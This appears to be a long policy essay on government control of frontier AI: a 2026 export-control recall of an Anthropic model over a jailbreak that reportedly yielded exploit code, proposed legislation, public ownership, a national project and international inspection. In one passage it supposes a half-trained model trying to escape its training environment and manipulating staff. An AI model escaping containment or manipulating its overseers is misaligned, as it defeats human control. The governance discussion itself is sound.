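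David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and imposed controls only when it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the department based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

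Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. In its view, the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. When Anthropic later repeated the exploit demonstration, every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code.

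Anthropic has a lot of money at stake in these claims, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the published evidence, the company has the stronger technical argument. The government's best defence is that nobody could be sure on 12 June that the jailbreak would stay narrow, and that officials can reverse a recall but not a successful attack on a power grid.

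### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, without consulting the public first. It had often sent these "is informed" letters to chip companies that sold to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

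Sending the weights of Fable 5 to someone in Beijing would clearly be a transfer of technology. When an ordinary user in Beijing types a question, however, a computer under Anthropic's control runs the model, and the user receives only the answer, never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology under the export rules. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules, and had written in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

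The department could respond that foreigners can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. But the rules already exempt finished software, even when foreigners could work out the code behind it with enough effort. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer explaining how to attack a computer might itself be controlled technology. That could justify blocking certain answers to foreigners, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

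The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but covered every foreign national. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use. The administration had also rescinded the Biden-era controls on model weights. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June but dropped its case after the order ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the case produced no ruling on the question.

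Because the department used export law, its order restricted access to Fable 5 based on nationality rather than danger. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone only because it could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, American criminals could have kept using the model with its alleged fault, and the company's own foreign engineers could not have helped to repair it.

### The Pentagon and the Defense Production Act

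Anthropic was already in court with the administration over its limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not drop its objections to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026. The designation shuts a supplier out of defence work and can stop other contractors from using its products in theirs.

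The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander cannot have a supplier object in the middle of an operation. That is a good reason to buy from someone else. But Congress passed the supply-chain laws to keep out products that an enemy might sabotage, while Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a second statute while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in mid-June, according to Rozenshtein. Hegseth celebrated the Fable 5 order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities.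 Neither fact proves that officials acted out of revenge, but with only a private letter and no published standard, they had no good way to show that they had not.

During the dispute, Pentagon officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. A president could probably use it to get the military priority access to an existing model. It is much less clear that he could make a developer retrain the model without its restrictions, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

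Another part of the Act lets the president demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but he or a later president could impose similar duties without a new law, as long as Congress kept renewing the Act. The Act does not plainly let the president forbid a model's release. The president can allocate scarce materials and facilities for national defence, and might try to slow a training run by directing chips elsewhere, but nobody has tested that use of the law in court.

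### The FRONTIER Act

The leading attempt to write federal powers over frontier models into law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It is based on a longer discussion draft they published in June. The bill defines frontier models by the 10^26 threshold, and a developer's duties increase with its revenue and resources. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

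The sponsors' June draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it access to all their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A violation that lasted a year could have cost $365 million, or about 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion.

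Under the draft, the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." This power would cover development, so the secretary could halt a training run or an experiment as well as a product. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A few minor software weaknesses would be unlikely to meet this definition.

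An order to stop is useful only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, WLRN reports. It would complement the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

The sharpest dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the draft, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt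 Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that states had held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trahan began to rework the bill so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, the federal deadline would replace the state's under the June approach, but companies would have to meet the 24-hour deadline under Trahan's revision. States could then respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But a company that wanted one procedure for the whole country would have to follow the strictest state's rules, so California could in effect set national policy.

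Trahan's version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

### A power in a statute and a power in a letter

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon both relied on statutes, so it would be misleading to call the Fable 5 order lawless. The order and the bills differ in whether Congress had this use in mind when it granted the power, and whether it said what officials must prove, who can check them and how a company can get the order lifted. A new law that let one official act on a vague phrase like "imminent catastrophic risk", without defining it or requiring prompt review, would share many of the faults of the June letter.

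Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei had asked for compulsory testing by outside experts two days before the letter arrived. The company's call was therefore not just a reaction to losing its product. According to Baker Botts, the draft bill that Anthropic later showed to Congress would require a judge's approval and bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model.

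The June order did badly by the standards Anthropic set out. The company did not know what it had to fix, its competitors could not tell whether they were next, and customers lost a service without warning. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said the law did not require such a review. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies, according to S&P Global.

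The letter did work quickly, taking both models offline within hours. A hearing would have let Anthropic argue its case, but an attacker could have acted in the meantime. Officials may also have secret evidence that they cannot safely show to a company. And no legislature can list every danger in advance. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The draft would not cover a model that helped to rig an election. Legislators have reason to be wary when a developer proposes to limit the government's power this tightly.

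Congress could pass a statute that lets the commerce secretary suspend a model at once but ends the suspension after, say, three days unless a judge has seen the evidence and agreed to extend it. A judge with security clearance could see secret material. Under such a law, the government could have stopped Fable 5 just as quickly on 12 June, but it would have had to defend its technical case to a judge by 15 June.

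Without a law of this kind, the threat of another letter puts pressure on companies to comply with the voluntary system. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order. After a request from the government, OpenAI at first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers, according to Spencer Fane. People who want more caution may welcome that result, but a company that depends on officials' goodwill also has a reason to please them in other ways, such as dropping its objections to how the military uses its models.

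### The new Congress and the Super Intelligence Force

If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

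Democrats alone cannot turn a bill into law while Trump is president. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Trump's administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. If he vetoed a bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

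Some Republicans are willing to work on AI safety. Celeste Maloy of Utah and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, published an outline of a separate AI bill in November. Moran is one of three chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress, but it cannot demand a company's records. Congressional committees can, and those led by Democrats could use subpoenas to question developers even if no bill passes.

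The administration's plans depend partly on the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that Trump set up to lead federal policy on advanced AI. Its report is due about 1 February 2027, just after the deadline for the first minimum standards under the White House Accord. The Force can recommend legislation or a new executive order, and its members can use the powers their agencies already have, but only Congress can give them new ones.

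## The state or the public owns the developer

A government that owned a developer could cancel a training run or hold back a release without proving its case to a judge, while regulators, auditors and courts have to persuade or compel a private developer. The public could also share in the profits. But public ownership can mean anything from a few non-voting shares to a takeover of the whole company, and these options transfer very different amounts of power.

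| Arrangement | What the state or the public gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Part of the profits | All control, including over who gets access |
| Public wealth fund | Part of the profits, to pay out or spend; votes only if its shares carry them | All control, if the fund does not vote |
| Controlling stake | All six powers, exercised through the board; half the seats give only a veto | Daily management, and duties to the other shareholders |
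| Government project run through contractors | All six powers over the project's models | Its staff, its expertise and any business outside the project |
| Full nationalisation | All six powers over everything the developer does | Nothing |

A state can also have control without income. In 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in US Steel that pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as moving jobs abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials stop a release while private shareholders kept all the profits.

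### The talks about a stake in OpenAI

In 2025 Altman first proposed giving the government a stake in OpenAI, according to a CNBC source cited in Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. In June 2026 the news site NOTUS revealed talks about a stake. Stein's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’* (2026) reports that on 5 June Trump confirmed he was talking with the heads of the largest AI companies about whether the government might acquire "pieces" of their firms. Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies".

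The size of the stake is less certain. Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told the Financial Times about "early conversations" over a 5% stake. OpenAI's executives suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and supports a yearly dividend for residents. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The plan might need an act of Congress.

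By early December nobody had announced a deal. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, and Trump later told TIME only that he "might" take stakes in the two companies, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He ruled out nationalising the leading developers, as Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

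Trump's example of a public stake is the government's deal with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government took about 9.9% of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the public some income but almost no say over the company's models.

The income would also be small at first. $42.6 billion shared among 340 million Americans is about $125 each. If the fund paid out 4% of its value every year, each person would receive $5 a year. OpenAI would have to become 100 times more valuable for the yearly payment to reach $500.

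A stake could also make the government a worse regulator. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a state that owns part of a developer may be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. Developers might even give the state a small number of shares to gain political protection. Kalash would put any shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and cap or suspend their votes. The companies would get no exemption from liability and no promise of a rescue. These conditions are sensible for sharing income, but they prevent the state from using its stake to make developers more careful.

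### Half the shares

Senator Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. In his New York Times article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of a technology that will affect everyone. He adds that the public has a claim on the resulting wealth because developers trained their models on humanity's collective writing, art and code, mostly without permission or payment.

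The argument about training data supports a public share of the income more strongly than it supports public voting rights. It also applies to more people than Sanders includes, because many of those whose work trained the models live outside the United States and would receive nothing from an American fund. His argument about billionaires supports public control only if the officials who vote the shares answer to the public.

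Sanders's bill, released on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales (Roll Call, 2026). An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would use the stock's votes to block harmful decisions and push for better ones (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The public would also have as many seats on each board as the other shareholders.

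The American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, points out that the companies would have to pay with newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the public would own 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the public half, the company would have to issue 100 more. Existing shareholders would then own half as much of the company as before. These shareholders include some of the largest American public pension plans, which stood to gain from Anthropic's listing, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

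With half the seats on a board, the public could block decisions but not make them alone. Its directors could refuse to approve a training run, but they would need another director's vote to order more safety tests. Shares alone would give the public even less power at Anthropic. Because of the founders' special share, half of the ordinary shares would carry at most a quarter of the general vote.

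Fortune (2026) noted that many of the most valuable AI companies were still unprofitable when Sanders released the bill. He replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and Trump could veto it if the next Congress passed it.

Some writers think half ownership is too little. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further, and contends that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether those inside are building an "extinction machine" or exaggerating to sell shares, and that the matter should not be left to the owners in either case. But a law that gave inspectors access could supply much of the information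 outsiders lack without a takeover.

### Control without ownership

In soft nationalisation, the state controls private developers through contracts, orders, shares or security rules without owning them outright. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points to companies such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing as examples. The US government typically owns no shares in its weapons makers, but it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own staff in their factories and limits what they may share with foreigners.

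AI developers depend much less on government money than Lockheed, which gets nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic won in 2025 was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.3% of the company's yearly revenue at its late-2026 rate. A threat to stop buying would have little effect by itself, so officials who want control have to rely on orders, such as the export letter that took Fable 5 offline.

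Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use, has faced several of these pressures. Since January 2026, export rules have required it to give the government part of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). In November its board reinstated the chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after letting him go, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board, Sen reports. On 1 December, Trump was also considering a government stake in the company, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia needed no government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

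Kalash regards such measures as the start of nationalisation. That is a loose use of the word, since private shareholders still choose the directors and keep most of the profits. But soft nationalisation deserves as much scrutiny as a takeover, because it can give officials real power without a vote in Congress, compensation for shareholders or a public statement of what the government controls.

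### The security case for a national project

Sanders wants to take power from a few owners, while supporters of a national project are more worried about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made their best-known case in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that no start-up could protect its model weights from Chinese spies. He thought such a weapon should be under a military chain of command, with the constitutional checks that already restrain the armed forces.

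Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might join voluntarily, through something like a defence contract or a joint venture, and that the state would not have to buy them. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their orders priority over those of other buyers.

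Companies probably need government help against foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without such help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But the government could help without owning the companies. Intelligence agencies could guard private data centres, vet staff and warn companies about attacks.

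A single project would also end the race between American companies. In the earlier example of two competing developers, an owner of both would earn 20 in total by racing and 100 by slowing down, so it would slow down. But if China had its own project, the United States would face the same temptation to race against it.

### What the Manhattan Project's contractors did

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but private companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran a uranium plant in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and the bombs and decided how to use them. It still owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories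 and hires contractors to run them.

An AGI project could copy the Manhattan Project's contracts, but it would start with an industry that already exists. In 1942 no company made atomic bombs, so the government created an industry in which it was the only customer. AI developers already have data centres, models and millions of customers. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on capital projects in less than three weeks.

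Taking the companies over would cost far more. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November 2026, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Together, those amounts equal about two-fifths of a year's federal spending. A president would also need authority from Congress to order a takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it.

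The state could find it harder to acquire staff than buildings. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Strict security clearance requirements could exclude many of the people the project needed, and some might go to work for a competitor abroad.

The Manhattan Project also offers little evidence that a state can keep a secret. Soviet spies worked inside it, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of an American design. The project also continued after it had lost its original purpose, which was to build a bomb before Germany did. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not succeed, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

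### Safeguards for a centralised project

Drawing on interviews with specialists, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards in case the US government centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. A central aim is to let the project stop, so its leaders should be willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that they cannot do so safely.

Under one plan, even a junior employee could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. Suppose an engineer halts a run because the half-trained model is trying to break out of its training environment. She might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk analysts. If they found the threat credible, the case would reach the project's board and a senior official within several more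 hours. The president could also order a halt.

The board would have to give its approval at each major step: before training, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model and before anyone gave it more access. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was below an agreed limit, and a supermajority would have to accept it. Nuclear regulators similarly expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

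Congress would give this board its legal authority. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise, who would rule on whether a model was safe and leave military and diplomatic strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which could only advise the president. The scientists who advised that committee were not full members.

The plan would give employees a protected way to report dangers and contest decisions. It would also separate the analysts who estimate risks from the managers who decide which to accept. Other staff would track foreign projects, work on ways to verify an international agreement, and limit the amount of research that AI systems could do on their own.

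With no domestic competitors, a single national project could keep to one set of limits, without the exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies. But a president who feared losing to China might pressure the board or choose compliant members. Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside the danger that such a project would concentrate power. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

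### The case against state control

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all state ownership, from minority stakes to outright takeovers. He sees a competitive market as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and customers show which ones work. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also fears that state ownership would threaten free speech. He would instead address AI's harms through general regulations and its effects on wealth through broad taxes.

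His case is strongest against a national project, which would rely entirely on one organisation's methods. It is weaker against a small, passive stake, because a shareholder without votes has no formal way to choose a company's technology.

A tax could raise about as much money as a public stake in the developer, with fewer conflicts of interest. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would entitle the public to 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of the original profit, so over time it would bring in roughly as much as raising the tax rate to 25%. Shares have the advantage that they can become valuable long before a company earns a profit.

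### Open global investment

Bostrom would keep AGI developers in the private sector and spread their ownership around the world. Under his open global investment model, people and governments in most countries could buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. A company could reserve shares with extra votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The host government would regulate the developers and could stop a release or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

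Investors would need reasons to believe that promise. Bostrom suggests putting it into laws and treaties and spreading data centres across several countries. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys to the data centres. If nine governments each had a key, and the data centres ran only while at least six sent a signal, any four could shut them down in protest at a seizure. Influential people who had invested would also oppose a takeover. Rival countries could share in the profits peacefully by investing, which might make them a little less eager to race or to sabotage an American project.

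Bostrom regards the current system as a rough version of his model, and the events of 2026 partly support that view. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had a stake in Anthropic worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. Abu Dhabi's state-backed MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports. But American policy has moved away from the model. In November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

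Bostrom claims that his model would be more equal than American nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at about 0.90–0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Taxes on the companies' profits would make his model more equal still, because governments could spend the money on people who own no shares.

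The comparison works better for money than for influence. At Anthropic, seven founders control 50.1% of the general vote. If the remaining votes were distributed as unequally as the world's shares, which have an inequality coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for all votes would be 1 − (0.499 × 0.09), or about 0.96. Votes would then be no more equally distributed than influence over the American project, assuming all Americans had equal influence. Bostrom could answer that this assumption is optimistic. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and Truman learned of it only after becoming president.

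Bostrom also compares his model with two international ones, based on the physics laboratory CERN and the satellite consortium Intelsat. Either might seem fairer or more legitimate to other countries, but governments would have to pay for it and negotiate a treaty. An AGI project modelled on CERN would also struggle to keep secrets because its staff would come from many countries. Intelsat is closer to what he wants, since members had votes in proportion to their investment and use. However, private investors could not take part. None of these models would by itself stop a country from starting a rival project.

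One objection to open investment is that it favours people who already have capital. Anyone may buy a share, but most of the world's people have little to invest, while founders and early investors would keep enormous fortunes. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair and asks what the realistic alternative is. A poor person in Kenya would probably have even less influence over an American government project. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, though they would have to choose to do so.

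Shareholders might also fail to stop a company from seizing power, especially if they profited from it. Bostrom replies that his model creates a "dual veto", because a dangerous plan would need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas in a national project it would need only the government's. However, the measures that protect the company from the state could weaken the state's veto. If a developer kept copies of its weights and some of its data centres abroad, as he suggests, an American order to shut down a model might not reach every copy. Bostrom also considers a version in which the government obstructs competitors so that there is only one AGI company. That company could pause without losing a race, but no competitor would be strong enough to check it.

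## International inspection, limits and prohibition

A government can slow down the developers in its own country by regulating or owning them, but it has no such authority over developers elsewhere. If it restrains its own companies and a rival country does not, it may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Some people therefore propose an international agreement to limit AI development everywhere, with inspectors to check compliance. Others want an agreement that bans anyone from building superintelligence.

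### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of strict American rules often argue that China would overtake the United States while American companies waited for permission. If superintelligence would be as decisive in war as Aschenbrenner thinks, even someone who fears it might want a democracy to get it before an authoritarian state does.

The United States has a small lead over China in AI models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Such estimates leave out unreleased models from either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the autumn that the United States was still ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The gap in chips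 is probably larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A seven-month lead is long enough to allow some rules but not others. A 30-day review of every American model would shorten the lead by about a month, and the lead would shrink no further as long as companies could start on the next model during the review. The "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks might be necessary would eliminate the lead. So the race argument is a weak objection to incident reports, audits and short reviews, but a strong objection to a long pause by one country.

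Some rules, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft, would also help the United States keep its lead. Slowing American companies may slow their followers too, since the followers learn from American research and train their models on the outputs of American models. China's own AI rules, which supporters of regulation also cite, mostly concern what chatbots tell the public, so they are poor evidence that China would slow its research.

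Whether two governments would agree to stop building superintelligence depends partly on whether they think they could control it. Suppose each government values being the only one to have it at 100, an agreed halt at 50, and losing the race at 0. If the builder loses control, both governments get −100. Let *p* be the chance that the builder keeps control.

If the rival has halted, racing is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 50 only when *p* is above 0.75. If the rival is racing, a government that joins has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*). Staying out is worth −100(1 − *p*), because the rival may still lose control. Racing is better than staying out by 50*p*, however small *p* is.

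With these invented figures, a government that put the chance of keeping control at 90% would race whatever its rival did, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A government that put it at 60% would halt if it was sure its rival had halted, and race otherwise. The first government would stop only if threatened with a penalty, but the second would need only reliable verification that its rival was keeping the agreement.

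Some company leaders say they would support slowing AI development if others slowed down too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. President Trump, by contrast, has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

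### An agency that inspects states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's records. They aim to notice quickly if eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, goes missing.

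The IAEA cannot close a plant or punish a government. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. In 1992 the agency's inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but other governments failed to agree on an effective response. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

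Inspections in Iraq had a different weakness, which was that inspectors checked the material Iraq declared and had little right to look for anything else. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency later gained wider access, but only in countries that accept an additional agreement.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would spread the benefits of its technology and monitor safeguards. It would start by testing frontier models, then help governments agree on safeguards, and only later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Belfield expected it to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and the international AI summits that began in 2023.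 Both have since weakened. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and many people at that year's summit thought it resembled a trade show, according to Chesterman.

### An agency that certifies regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organisation would check whether each country's regulator met a minimum standard and leave that regulator to inspect the companies.

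In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national aviation authorities, but does not inspect airlines. Other countries impose the penalties. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. The airlines lost business because of their regulator's faults, which gave them a reason to want better regulation.

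Under the proposal for AI, certified countries would not buy products made with AI from an uncertified country or sell that country advanced chips. A government would not have to give foreign inspectors access to its companies' model weights, and could regulate in its own way as long as it met the standard.

The certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator, though, and the American and Chinese governments both want their own developers to win. An import ban would be hard to apply, since almost any product might involve AI in its design or manufacture. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a military project could escape it. The United States might not earn a certificate at present, because no federal law sets safety standards for frontier models.

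### A treaty on chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines inspections with a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would copy part of that bargain by allowing only countries that complied with the new agency's safeguards to import the most advanced AI chips.

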